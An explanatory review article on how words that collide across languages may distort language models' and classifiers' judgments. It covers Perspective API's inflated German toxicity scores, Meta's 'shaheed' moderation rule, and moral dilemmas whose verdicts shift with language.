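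Suppose a middle layer gives *flower* a score of 12 and the Chinese character a score of 9. Most of the score is common to both, but the 3-point difference makes the English word about 20 times as likely.

Wendler and colleagues favour the view that the middle layers contain shared concepts. They treated the internal states as points in space and found that these lay partly outside the directions that correspond to words of any language. They concluded that Llama-2 works with concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages, rather than first translating into English and working from there.

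One of the findings by Schut and colleagues also supports this view, although they argue that models reason in an English-centred way. They took a model's internal states for "The capital of Canada" in two languages and mixed them in varying proportions. The model was about as accurate with the mixtures as with the originals, and only the language of its answer changed. This would make sense if each state were the sum of a shared fact and a separate language component, for example:

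$$h = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}$$

The two views are compatible if models learn shared concepts mostly from English text, which makes the concepts resemble English words. But the views lead to different expectations about collisions. If a model converted *cravate* into the English word *tie*, every meaning of *tie* would come with it. If it converted *cravate* into the concept of a necktie, the meaning "cord" would be unlikely to come with it, though a concept learned from English could keep some of the associations of its English name.

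Claude had to list several meanings for *huochai*, which means only a match for lighting fires, and it included a football match. No single concept covers both meanings of *match*, so the error seems to have come through the English word. But the task itself may have prompted this. A model that knows the translation "match" could go through the English word's meanings to fill the list, even if it never does so when reading a Chinese story.

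Both studies also examined words that a model was about to write. A model's judgment of a comment depends on how it interprets the comment's words, and neither study tested whether words pick up extra English meanings when a model reads them.

### Five meanings for every word

Badanin and colleagues tried to measure how often wrong meanings appear. They chose the 100 English words with the most meanings in WordNet, a lexical database, and had GPT-4o translate each into nine languages: Russian, French, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, German, Portuguese, Spanish and Hindi. Then they asked 16 models to give five distinct meanings of each translated word, with three example sentences per meaning, writing each request in the word's own language. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the answers with a dictionary of that language and rejected any meaning it didn't find there.

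The average share of rejected meanings ranged from 20% for Apertus-70B to 41% for Llama-3.1-8B. To find out where the wrong meanings came from, the researchers translated rejected meanings from Llama models into English and checked them against an English dictionary. About 70% were valid meanings of the English word.

The demand for exactly five meanings makes the rates much higher than they would be in ordinary use. If a word has $k$ meanings in the dictionary, a model that gives five different ones must get at least this share wrong:

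$$\frac{5-k}{5} \quad \text{for } k < 5$$

Even a careful native speaker asked for five meanings of a word that has only two would get three wrong, an error rate of 60%. The researchers discarded answers with fewer than five meanings, so a model that correctly stopped after two got no credit. They call this requirement a stress test and argue that stronger models run out of real meanings later. But the judge checked each meaning separately, so a model could also lower its error rate by rephrasing one correct meaning several times. This may help explain why Qwen3-8B, a small model, had a slightly lower average rate than GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

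The judge is another source of error. It agreed with native speakers on 77% of meanings, and the 23% on which they disagreed is about the share that most models supposedly got wrong. If the judge were equally likely to err in either direction, a model with no wrong meanings would still have a rate of 23%. The errors can't have been spread so evenly, because Apertus had a rate of only 8.6% in Russian, but the example shows that the absolute figures aren't very reliable. In a small check by hand, 41 of the 75 meanings (55%) that Llama-3.3-70B gave for 15 Russian words were wrong, compared with 30% in the automated results for all the Russian words, although the 15 may have been unusually hard.

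The ranking of the models is more dependable, because four judges put them in almost the same order. But the judges agreed with one another on 85 to 93% of meanings, more often than any of them agreed with people, so they probably shared some mistakes.

The Spanish results probably have more to do with the dictionary than with the models. The average rate in Spanish was about 41%, compared with 19 to 21% in French, Italian and Portuguese, and even the best model in Spanish reached 33%. Models have far more Spanish than Portuguese to learn from, so weak Spanish is an unlikely explanation. Badanin and colleagues mention patchy dictionary coverage as one possibility, along with differences in training data and in how much Spanish has borrowed from English.

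Gaps in a dictionary would also inflate the 70%. If a Spanish dictionary omits a real meaning that the Spanish word shares with its English translation, the judge rejects the meaning in Spanish and then accepts it in English. The English words were the ones with the most meanings in WordNet, and the judge had instructions to accept a meaning that was "close", so even an invented meaning might match a dictionary entry. Comparing the meanings with the dictionary entries for other, equally ambiguous English words would have shown how often such matches happen by chance.

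Badanin and colleagues don't claim to know what caused each error. A wrong meaning may come from English, from a third language or from no particular language. They suspect, for example, that a French expression contributed when a model used Italian *ascensore* ("elevator") for spiritual elevation. Some of their examples also involve a shared spelling. Models used Portuguese *link* for a bond between people, although Portuguese speakers use it only for web links and the like. The rates for European languages therefore combine collisions with confusions between look-alikes.

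The study establishes that collisions occur across different scripts and in models that were among the best of 2025. Many of the examples are hard to explain without the influence of English. But the study provides little evidence of how often collisions occur in ordinary text, since it gave the models each word alone. A model that defines *cravate* as a cord when asked for a fifth meaning may well interpret the word as a necktie in a French story about a wedding.

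### What a second language does to English

Other languages can also influence English. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) studied this with 40 small models that had the same design and vocabulary. Some were trained only on English, and others on English and one of eight languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

The researchers wanted to know whether a second language changes where English concepts lie between opposites such as "individualism" and "collectivism", "honor" and "shame", or "white" and "red". For instance, "wedding dress" might lie closer to "red" in a model that was also trained on Chinese. They wrote 50 such pairs and fixed them before looking at any results.

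Two models can't be compared directly, because each arranges its internal numbers in its own way. The researchers therefore rotated one model's space until 3,000 common English words matched those of the other as closely as possible. Then they took 1,000 different English concepts and measured their positions along each contrast. If $x$ is the list of numbers for a concept and $\hat{u}$ is the direction from one opposite to the other, the position is

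$$x \cdot \hat{u}$$

The disagreement between two models is the average distance between these positions. English-only models that differ only in the random numbers at the start of training also disagree, so the researchers subtracted their average disagreement.

A bilingual model can't match an English-only model on both the amount of English and the total training, so the researchers compared models matched on English and models matched on total training. They also repeated each comparison with different English documents for the two models, in case shared documents affected the result. Every bilingual model trained for 1,500 steps in English and 1,500 in the other language, at about 33,000 tokens per step.

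| Held equal | Steps for the English-only model | English documents | Median extra disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 1,500 | same | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | 1,500 | different | 0.18 |
| Total training | 3,000 | same | 0.53 |
| Total training | 3,000 | different | 0.32 |

The extra disagreement was above zero in all four comparisons, so neither a shortage of English nor the choice of documents can fully explain it. Adding a second language had a modest effect, increasing disagreement by roughly 7 to 17% over the level among English-only models, which was 2.26 after 1,500 steps and 3.20 after 3,000.

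The shift was much larger in the layers than in the embeddings (0.386 against 0.014 on average) and peaked in the middle layers. Part of this gap comes from scale, since English-only models also differ from each other about 20 times more in the layers than in the embeddings. But the peak remained when the researchers scaled all the vectors to the same length. This suggests that comparing embeddings alone could miss much of another language's influence.

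The control words count against the conclusion that the models absorbed another culture's values. The researchers included 100 common physical terms, such as parts of the body, which should hardly vary between cultures. These shifted by 0.483, more than the main concepts did. Learning a second language apparently rearranged the models' English in general, including the concepts related to values.

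The cause could be collisions, different word associations in the two languages, or competition for capacity in a small model. Mukherjee and colleagues say their controls can't separate these. They trained only one model per second language for each condition, and no model received extra text of some other kind, such as the second language's documents in English translation. Such a control would have shown whether the language itself mattered or only the additional content.

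The experiment also didn't test what the models wrote. A concept can move slightly towards "shame" without changing any verdict, so the experiment shows that one language can affect the representation of another, but not whether this ever causes a value error.

### *Shaheed* and "martyr"

Arabic *shaheed* is a better test of whether collisions matter for value judgments, because people have lost posts and accounts over it. Until 2024, Meta removed any Facebook or Instagram post that used the word for someone on its list of dangerous individuals. Meta (2023) told the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, that it presumed the word to mean "martyr". English speakers usually call someone a martyr as praise, so Meta treated *shaheed* as praise too.

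*Shaheed* and *martyr* overlap in meaning, as *cravate* and *tie* do, but differ in moral weight. According to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024), people also use *shaheed* for victims of accidents, disasters and terrorist attacks, and as a first name. New Zealand's government used the plural for the victims of the Christchurch shooting. Under Meta's rule, someone who complained about the state of a road could have the post removed if the road's name contained *shaheed* and the name of a designated person.

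Meta's published rules had included an English sentence calling a convicted terrorist a martyr as an example of forbidden praise. In the Arabic version, Meta translated "martyr" as *shaheed*. The Board found that this translation, though not necessarily wrong, didn't justify treating the two words as equivalent everywhere.

People knowingly created this apparent lexical collision. Meta acknowledged in its request that English has no direct equivalent for the word and that it was probably removing many posts that praised nobody. It kept the rule because moderators could apply it quickly to enormous numbers of posts. The rule required removal whatever the writer meant, so explaining the word to a moderator would have changed nothing, and the removals were therefore not value errors.

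Meta told the Board that a classifier for Arabic, a program that sorts posts by whether they break the rules, carried out the first review. Meta says in its reply to the Board, *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* (2024), that it trains its classifiers on moderators' decisions. If moderators removed every post that combined *shaheed* with a listed name, a classifier could learn the pattern from Arabic posts alone and reproduce the rule without linking *shaheed* to the English word "martyr".

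Posts about people who were not on the list would be more revealing, because the rule allowed *shaheed* for them. If a classifier flagged such a post but stopped doing so when the word's meaning was clear, that would be a value error. The Board thought the blanket rule encouraged such wrongful removals, but they could come from moderators' own mistakes, from a classifier that had learned to react to the word itself, or from a collision with "martyr". Researchers would have to test the classifier to tell these causes apart, and Meta declined to publish its accuracy by language.

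The figures on the scale of the problem also need care. Meta estimated that *shaheed* led to more removals than any other word or phrase, but according to a footnote, it based this on staff feedback, not a statistical analysis. After the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza, researchers working for the Board reviewed more than 12,000 public posts with the word and found only two that supported Hamas. They could see only posts that were still online, so the count excluded anything Meta had already removed.

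The Board recommended ending the ban. Meta would remove posts that call a listed person *shaheed* only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack Meta has listed. Some members preferred to keep the ban or relax it less, because terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers. These members accepted that the word has other meanings but gave more weight to the danger.

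Meta agreed in July 2024 to adopt the change in full. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports that the Board's data team later found a 19.5% increase in daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. Some of the increase may reflect events in the news. The rest suggests that the old rule had suppressed a good deal of speech, but it can't show what the classifier had learned, because a new rule changes both the moderators' decisions and the examples the classifier learns from.

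## Toxicity scores for text in other languages

Meta declined to publish how accurate its classifiers are in each language. Outsiders can measure this for Perspective API, a program that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. It scores any text between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that would probably make someone leave a discussion. The score is therefore a value judgment. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the program, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

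Perspective scores everything it is given as part of the text, so researchers cannot explain a word to it. To check for a suspected value error, they have to compare the scores of a text and its translation, or change a word and score the text again.

### German tweets and their translations

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) asked whether Perspective is biased against German. They collected 2.67 million random tweets from 11 European countries, including 733,451 from Austria, Germany and Switzerland. They also collected 1.22 million German and 1.45 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, and the summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia pages that exist in both German and English. They scored the random tweets in September 2022 and the rest between September and December 2023. They also translated the vaccine tweets into English with Argos Translate and scored the translations.

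| German texts | Compared with | Median, German | Median, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets from German-speaking countries | Random tweets from other European countries | 0.075 | 0.023 |
| Vaccine tweets | Italian vaccine tweets | 0.132 | 0.026 |
| Vaccine tweets | Their English translations | 0.132 | 0.012 |

Both versions in the last row have the same content, so that result can't be explained by German speakers being ruder on Twitter. But a translation program could tone down swearwords. Nogara and colleagues therefore compared 10,000 German tweets individually with their translations, and did the same for Italian. The median gap was 0.085 for German and close to zero for Italian. They also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. To produce both results, the program would have had to soften tweets when translating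 from German and make them harsher when translating into it.

The German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher for toxicity than the English ones, even though encyclopedia articles rarely contain rude language. The mood of German Twitter users is therefore even less likely to explain the higher German scores.

The gap of 0.085 is 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, though Nogara and colleagues describe it as German being 8.5% more toxic. Most tweets score only a few points, and the German median was 11 times that of the translations. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the scores also have no absolute meaning. A score of 0.13 doesn't mean that 13% of readers would object, so only comparisons are informative.

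Some earlier findings now look doubtful. For example, Hoseini and others used Perspective to compare Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory and found the German ones more toxic than the English ones. The German messages may have been more toxic, but Perspective would probably have scored them higher even if they were not.

### From scores to removals

Even the German median is far below 0.7, the threshold that Jigsaw recommended, so a typical tweet would stay online in either language. But in the sample of 10,000 tweets, a moderator who removed everything above 0.7 would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in translation. Across the thresholds that Nogara and colleagues tried, the median increase was 430% for tweets and 410% for users, or more than five times as many removals. These are relative increases, so they matter less if only a few translations scored above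 the threshold. Separate thresholds for each language could offset some of the gap.

Nogara and colleagues also report that the gap grew with the German score (a correlation of 0.9) and conclude that the bias is worse for more toxic tweets. This doesn't follow. Let $G$ be a tweet's German score and $E$ the score of its translation. Even if the two were completely unrelated, the gap $G - E$ would still correlate with $G$, because $G$ is part of it:

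$$\operatorname{corr}(G-E,\;G) = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sqrt{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_E^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_E$ are the spreads of the German and English scores. If the English spread is half the German one, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.89$. The reported figure is therefore about what we would expect without any special bias against toxic tweets.

The gap may also have affected language models. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text. A developer who applied one threshold across several languages would presumably have removed too much German text.

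### Is *die* to blame?

German *die* ("the") is spelled like the English verb, which is common in threats. In *Die Ärzte sagen, die Impfung hilft* ("The doctors say the vaccination helps"), a model that confused the two words could detect a threat in each half of the sentence. According to Lee in *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google’s AI Tool*, the researchers considered this explanation but found no specific word that raised the scores.

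The German scores also had sharp peaks, while the scores in other languages formed a smooth curve. More than a tenth of the random German tweets had one of just ten scores, identical to eight decimal places. Nogara and colleagues called tweets with these scores abnormal. They then trained two standard classifiers to tell abnormal tweets from normal ones by their words, and neither did better than chance.

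The ten words most typical of abnormal tweets were *nicht* (not), *die*, *sie* (they or she), *man* (one), *ist* (is), *zu* (to), *sich* (oneself), *wenn* (when), *nur* (only) and *dass* (that). Tweets with these words scored slightly higher, but tweets without them had the same peaks.

Only one of the ten words, *die*, looks like a threatening English word. German *war* ("was") also looks like one and is very common, but it isn't among the ten. All ten are everyday words that appear more often in longer tweets, so tweet length could explain why they stood out.

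This is good evidence that *die* didn't cause the peaks, but weaker evidence that it didn't raise German scores in general. If *die* had raised many scores a little without moving them onto a peak, a comparison of abnormal with normal tweets could have missed the effect. The classifiers also left out words that appeared in fewer than 1% of tweets, which probably excluded rarer look-alikes such as *dick* ("thick" or "fat"). Scoring the same tweets with and without *die* would be a more direct test, but Nogara and colleagues don't report doing this.

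The peaks suggest a technical fault, because different sentences should get at least slightly different scores, whatever words they contain. Hartmann and colleagues mention that Jigsaw rescaled its scores using a sample of text that was half toxic. A mistake in this step for German could both raise the scores and bunch them together, but that is only a guess. Nogara and colleagues couldn't inspect the program and left the cause open.

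### Dutch as a further check

Dutch also has the word *die*, which means "that" or "who", as in *de arts die belde* ("the doctor who called"). If the English verb "die" had raised German scores, it should have raised Dutch scores too. Nogara and colleagues didn't test this, but their comparison group of random tweets included the Netherlands and Belgium, and its scores had no peaks. The Netherlands supplied roughly an eighth of the group. If a tenth of the Dutch scores had been concentrated on ten values, those values would have made up more than 1% of the group's scores and should have been visible. A small general rise in Dutch scores could still have gone unnoticed.

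Different models may have scored the Dutch and German text, which complicates the comparison. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) report in *A New Generation of Perspective API* that Jigsaw launched Dutch and nine other languages in December 2021 with a new multilingual model. Jigsaw was still using older models, trained separately for each language, for German, Italian and five others. It planned to move these languages to the new model over time, but it isn't clear whether German had moved by September 2022.

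*Die* is an unlikely cause in either case. If German still had its own model, that model had probably learned little English to confuse it with. If German had moved, it shared a model with Dutch, whose scores apparently had no peaks. This is an inference from the dates, and neither team tested it. The dates also make Italian the fairest comparison for German, since both languages were due to move. Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, whose Wikipedia texts also had no peaks, were already on the new model.

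The new model has no vocabulary of tokens, so a shared token can't be the problem there. It reads text as bytes, with one byte for each unaccented letter. At each position $i$, it looks at blocks of one to four bytes and mixes them:

$$\hat{X}_i = \sum_{b=1}^{4} P_{b,i}\,X_{b,i}$$

$X_{b,i}$ is the list of numbers for the block of length $b$, and $P_{b,i}$ is the weight the model gives that block. The four weights add up to 1. *Die* fits into a block of three bytes, and the model starts from the same numbers for those bytes in Dutch, German and English. Reading characters therefore doesn't protect a model from look-alikes. It also rules out separating vocabulary entries by language, because there are none. Lees and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 38 million labelled records, most of them English, so an English association with *die* could have reached other languages through these shared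 numbers.

Researchers have little time left to test this on Perspective, which will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts, but after the closure researchers won't be able to change a word in one of those texts and score it again. The German results may also be out of date, because Jigsaw retrained its models without announcing every change. In one case, a later version changed the label of about 10,000 English prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

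### Words that do mislead a classifier

Nozza (2021) found clearer cases of words that cause misclassification. The study tested hate-speech classifiers in English, Italian and Spanish on a language they had not been trained on (zero-shot transfer). An analysis of individual classifications showed that the classifiers mislabelled taboo exclamations as hate speech. The Italian phrase *porca puttana* literally insults a woman, but people also shout it over things like a broken washing machine.

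This may be a lexical collision like that of *shaheed* and "martyr". A dictionary would translate *puttana* as "whore", but English speakers usually direct that word at a person, while Italians often use *puttana* to vent frustration. A classifier trained on English posts could therefore score *puttana* as being as toxic as "whore". Italians also use *puttana* as an insult, so a classifier trained on Italian posts has to distinguish the two uses too, but its training data at least includes both.

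Some failures in such a test have causes other than misread words. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (2022), which uses the same data, reports that the English and Spanish posts came from one competition and the Italian posts from two others. The organisers may have used different criteria to separate hateful posts from harmless ones, which would make transfer look worse.

Perspective's multilingual model also misjudged sentences containing particular words. Lees and colleagues had native speakers write sentence templates in 12 languages and filled them with terms for various groups of people. At least half the time, harmless Korean and Japanese sentences with certain words for "homosexual" scored higher than toxic sentences without those words. The model had evidently learned to associate these words with abuse, but the test can't show whether it learned this from Korean and Japanese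 comments or from the much larger number of English ones.

### Word lists and ambiguity within one language

Many words have both an offensive and a harmless sense within a single language. The English word *cracker* is both a name for a biscuit and an insult for white people. For this reason, HateCheck, a set of English test sentences from 2021, includes harmless words that are spelled like slurs. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that *bitch* always referred to dogs or other animals in one collection of historical newspapers. A filter that drops every document containing a listed word would have removed those articles. The developers of C4, a large collection of training text, used such a filter.

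The same method can flag harmless foreign words if a list isn't restricted to its own language. An English list that includes *dick* would remove a German recipe that says to slice the bread *dick* ("thick"). This is the simplest kind of mix-up between languages, like the Catalan search that flagged *Pet*.

Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, machine-translated 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages and searched the results for toxic words, using a separate list for each language. Native speakers then checked the flagged sentences in eight of those languages.

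| Language | Flagged sentences | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 49 | 29 | 59.2% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 35.8% |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 5.9% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 0.9% |
| French | 898 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 0% |

The last column, which Costa-jussà and colleagues call the false positive rate, is the share of flagged sentences that were flagged wrongly, not the share of all sentences. The Chinese list wrongly flagged only about one sentence in 16,000. Kinyarwanda had a much lower rate in the last column but more than ten times as many wrong flags. The original sentences came from templates that repeated each description an average of about 780 times, so a single ambiguous word could account for a large part of the Persian total.

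The researchers attribute wrong flags to list entries that are toxic only in some contexts. These entries are ambiguous within Chinese or Persian, and no English word in the text is involved. English may still have contributed to the errors. Translators produced most of the lists from an English original, and they could have translated an English insult as a Persian word with a common innocent use. Costa-jussà and colleagues mention translation errors and English-centred entries as possible sources of bias. The counts don't show how many of the 427 Persian mistakes came from translation.

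### Bias in sentiment scores

A word can also take on more negative associations from another language without changing its meaning. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, give the example of English *foreigner* and Japanese *gaijin*, which mean about the same, although *gaijin* is more negative.

They studied models that rate how positive a text is on a scale from 1 to 5. The test sentences came in pairs that differed only in the person they mentioned, such as "The conversation with that person was annoying" and the same sentence with "that Korean person". The two should get the same rating. If $R$ is the rating, $a$ the neutral or majority term and $b$ the minority term, the average bias over $N$ pairs is

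$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[R(s_i \mid a) - R(s_i \mid b)\bigr].$$

A value of 0.12 would mean that the minority term costs one point in 12 out of every 100 sentences.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared three models for rating German text. One had a German base and was trained on German product reviews. The other two had a multilingual base, one trained on the same German reviews and the other only on English reviews. The multilingual model trained on German reviews was far more biased against ethnic minorities than the German-base model and often gave sentences about them the lowest possible rating. The multilingual model trained on English reviews was less biased than that, but still more biased than the German-base model.

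Since the first two models learned from the same reviews, the jump must come from the multilingual base. It could have absorbed prejudices from text in other languages. The researchers note that German prejudices, such as those against Arabs, overlap with those in other Western languages, while Japanese prejudices concern groups such as Okinawans. The model with a multilingual base and English reviews was indeed no more biased than the Japanese model on the Japanese race test. But the multilingual base also has a different vocabulary, which may split German words into less suitable pieces, and the researchers leave open whether that matters.

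Explaining the word might change the low ratings if the vocabulary caused the prejudice. It wouldn't change them if the prejudice came from elsewhere, so in that case the ratings are not value errors.

### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Newer classifiers still do much better in some languages than in others. TextDetox's *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 15 Languages* (2025), a freely available model, has an F1 score of 0.90 in English and 0.91 in French but only 0.52 in German and 0.51 in Arabic. F1, where 1 is a perfect score, reflects both false alarms and missed cases. The low German score may therefore come from missed insults, and doesn't show that this model also treats harmless German as toxic.

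Bokaei, Magdy and Webber published the broadest recent test, *When Does Hate Transfer?*, in October 2026. They trained a separate version of Llama-3-8B on hate-speech data in each of 14 languages and tested every version in all 14. The version trained on English scored 78 out of 100 in French, 74 in Spanish and 69 in German, while versions trained on those languages scored 94, 90 and 90. The version trained on Chinese scored only 38 in Arabic, close to the 33 a model would get by giving every post the same label. A score that low suggests a tendency to give the same label more than it suggests misread words. The datasets also came from different teams and platforms, so some of the drop between languages probably reflects different ideas of what counts as hate.

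Bokaei and colleagues found that transfer worked better between similar languages, and two smaller models from Google's Gemma family showed the same broad pattern. Their Malay results are especially relevant to look-alike words. The Malay score was 78 for a model trained only on Malay, 62 for one trained on all 14 languages, including all the same Malay examples, and 80 for one trained on just Malay and Indonesian. If offensive look-alikes such as *banci* and *butuh* caused most of the errors, adding Indonesian should have lowered the Malay score.

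## Moral judgments that change with the language

A moral dilemma contains much more text than a tweet, and the verdict usually depends on several considerations. Since 2024, researchers have given language models the same dilemmas in several languages. In the larger studies, the verdict changed with the language for roughly 12 to 28% of the dilemmas. None of these studies recorded how the models understood individual words, so lexical interference could explain all, some or none of the differences.

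### Nine dilemmas in six languages

Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, gave ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama2Chat-70B five dilemmas from a psychological test called the Defining Issues Test and four newer ones in the same format. In one of the newer ones, a software engineer must either officiate at his best friend's wedding or fix a bug that endangers customers' privacy. The model says what he should do, then picks the four most important of twelve considerations and ranks them. Some concern self-interest, such as whether he will lose his job, and others concern social rules or general principles like justice. The main score counts only the principles:

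$$P = 10 \sum_{i=1}^{4} (5-i)\, s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the consideration in place $i$ appeals to a general principle and 0 if it doesn't. A model that ranks such considerations first and third gets 40 + 20 = 60.

Khandelwal and colleagues translated the dilemmas with Google's translation service, and native speakers suggested changes to only one or two words per dilemma. GPT-4 scored 55.7 in English, 54.1 in Spanish, 53.3 in Russian, 49.4 in Chinese, 47.4 in Swahili and 42.4 in Hindi. ChatGPT's score fell from 48.1 in English to 25.6 in Hindi. They link the low scores in Hindi and Swahili to a shortage of training text. They speculate that the verdicts in Russian, which differed most from the others, reflect the values of Russian society.

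The gap between GPT-4's English and Hindi scores varied widely between dilemmas, which a shortage of Hindi text doesn't explain. GPT-4 scored 64 in English and 27 in Hindi on whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, but 64 in English and 67 in Hindi on who should be first author of a scientific paper. The drug dilemma is a textbook case that English writers have discussed for decades, while researchers wrote the authorship dilemma in 2023, so GPT-4's training data may have included more good English answers to the drug dilemma. A misread Hindi word could also have lowered the score on a single dilemma, but nobody checked for misreadings.

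### One Model, Many Morals

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger comparison. The 2026 revision covers 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, tested in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of the four sets of dilemmas were originally in English and one in Chinese. The researchers translated these with SeamlessM4T, a model that native speakers had preferred to several others on a sample. For the fourth set, UniMoral, people had written and judged dilemmas separately in each language.

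On the dilemmas from English, the models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish ones in 18% of cases, from their Russian ones in 20% and from their Chinese ones in 21%. On the dilemmas from Chinese, the English and Chinese verdicts differed in 18% of cases. On UniMoral, which involved no translation, the models agreed with native speakers best in English, with an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

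Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the dilemmas fully explains these gaps. They also found that the reasoning varied less than the verdicts. In five of the six languages, the best model's explanations focused mostly on consequences, while in Hindi they focused more on duties. They infer that models apply much the same moral ideas in every language instead of adopting the norms of each language's speakers.

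The UniMoral scores are hard to compare across languages because each language had its own 194 dilemmas, and some sets may have been harder than others. The Hindi score is also suspiciously low. If two answers are equally common, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.5.

Some of the scores for individual languages and tasks suggest a problem with the instructions or the answer format. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 on questions about justice in Hindi but 0.13 on questions about duties in Hindi. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.88 on questions about overall well-being in English but 0.16 on the same questions in Russian, on which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.85. A model that understood the questions poorly would guess, and guessing would score well above 0.13 or 0.16. More likely, the models confused the codes for the two answers,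 kept repeating one answer, or replied in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Each combination of language and task had its own instructions, which may account for some of the disagreement between languages.

The study's translation check was also too coarse to catch a wrong word. Farid and colleagues plotted embeddings of whole scenarios, ten per group, and found that the translations of each scenario lay close together. Changing one word in a scenario would barely move its embedding, even if the change reversed the verdict.

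In another part of the study, the researchers measured which values a text emphasised. They translated an English dictionary that scores words for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and kept the English score for each translated word. This method assumes that lexical collisions don't occur. If such a dictionary translated "martyr" as *shaheed*, it would give the moral weight of the English word to an Arabic report that used *shaheed* for the victims of a road accident.

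### Misread situations and a typology of errors

One of the study's examples shows how a misunderstanding can affect a verdict. Someone stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer overworked herself and is taking a break. In English, the model accepted this explanation as reasonable. In Arabic, it rejected the explanation on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively and that continuing with her would be pointless. In Russian, it accepted the explanation but took the break as a possible sign that the trainer was inefficient. The model seems to have misunderstood the situation in both Arabic and Russian, but only the Arabic verdict was wrong.

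Farid and colleagues don't trace either misunderstanding to a particular word, and none of the five types in their typology of errors is specific to misread words. The types are ill-fitting ethical frameworks, different verdicts on equivalent dilemmas, uneven reasoning, weakened moral signals, and values that carry different weight in different languages. The Arabic verdict belongs to the second type, which also includes verdicts that differ because of a real difference in values. The researchers developed the typology from 180 explanations, 30 in each language, but their counts don't establish how many errors began with a misread word.

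### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

In most of these experiments, a model reads the dilemma and reasons about it in the same language. Li, Kang and De Bie varied these two languages separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026). They used 847 English stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were "the asshole" in a conflict, and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese collection. DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit stories into Chinese, and Qwen3-235B translated the others into English. Nine models judged every story in all four combinations of input and reasoning language.

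On the Reddit stories, the share of writers whom a model judged to be in the wrong changed by 7.2 percentage points on average when the language of the reasoning was switched, and by 3.5 points when the language of the story was switched. The results for the Chinese stories were almost the same. Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, but they still ranked moral considerations in much the same order.

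These averages understate how many verdicts changed, because shifts toward harsher and more lenient verdicts cancel out. When only the language of the Reddit stories changed, Claude Sonnet 4's overall severity shifted by about 3 points, but 13% of its verdicts changed, about 8% in one direction and 5% in the other. Across the nine models, changing only the story's language altered 12 to 28% of verdicts on the Reddit stories and 12 to 22% on the Chinese ones. Changing only the reasoning's language altered 12 to 32% and 8 to 24%, respectively. By this measure, the story's language mattered about as much as the reasoning's, and on the Chinese stories it mattered more for seven of the nine models.

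Separating the language of the story from the language of the reasoning helps narrow down where interference could have occurred. If the story stays in English and only the reasoning switches to Chinese, the model can't have misread a Chinese word in the story. It could still describe the conflict in its reasoning with a Chinese word that is milder or harsher than the English one, which would be a lexical collision in the model's own text.

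Some verdicts clearly changed for reasons other than lexical interference. In one story, a couple take in the wife's sister and brother-in-law, who have lost their home to medical debts, and ask them not to shower together. One model's verdict in English was that the request was unfair to guests under great stress. Its verdict in Chinese was that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in a Chinese family. The model interpreted the events correctly both times, so explaining a word wouldn't have changed the verdict. Li and colleagues chose this case because the change was large. They had told the models to be native speakers who think only in the assigned language, which may have encouraged the models to apply presumed Chinese norms. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, which could have affected the verdicts.

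### Six explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | Where verdicts should change | What should remove the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical interference | On dilemmas that contain a colliding word | Replacing that word with one that has no misleading counterpart |
| Weaker comprehension | On all kinds of dilemmas, especially in languages with little training text | Better knowledge of the language |
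| Altered translation | On dilemmas whose translation adds, drops or softens something | A more faithful translation |
| Uneven safety training | On topics that safety training covered in only some languages | The same training in every language |
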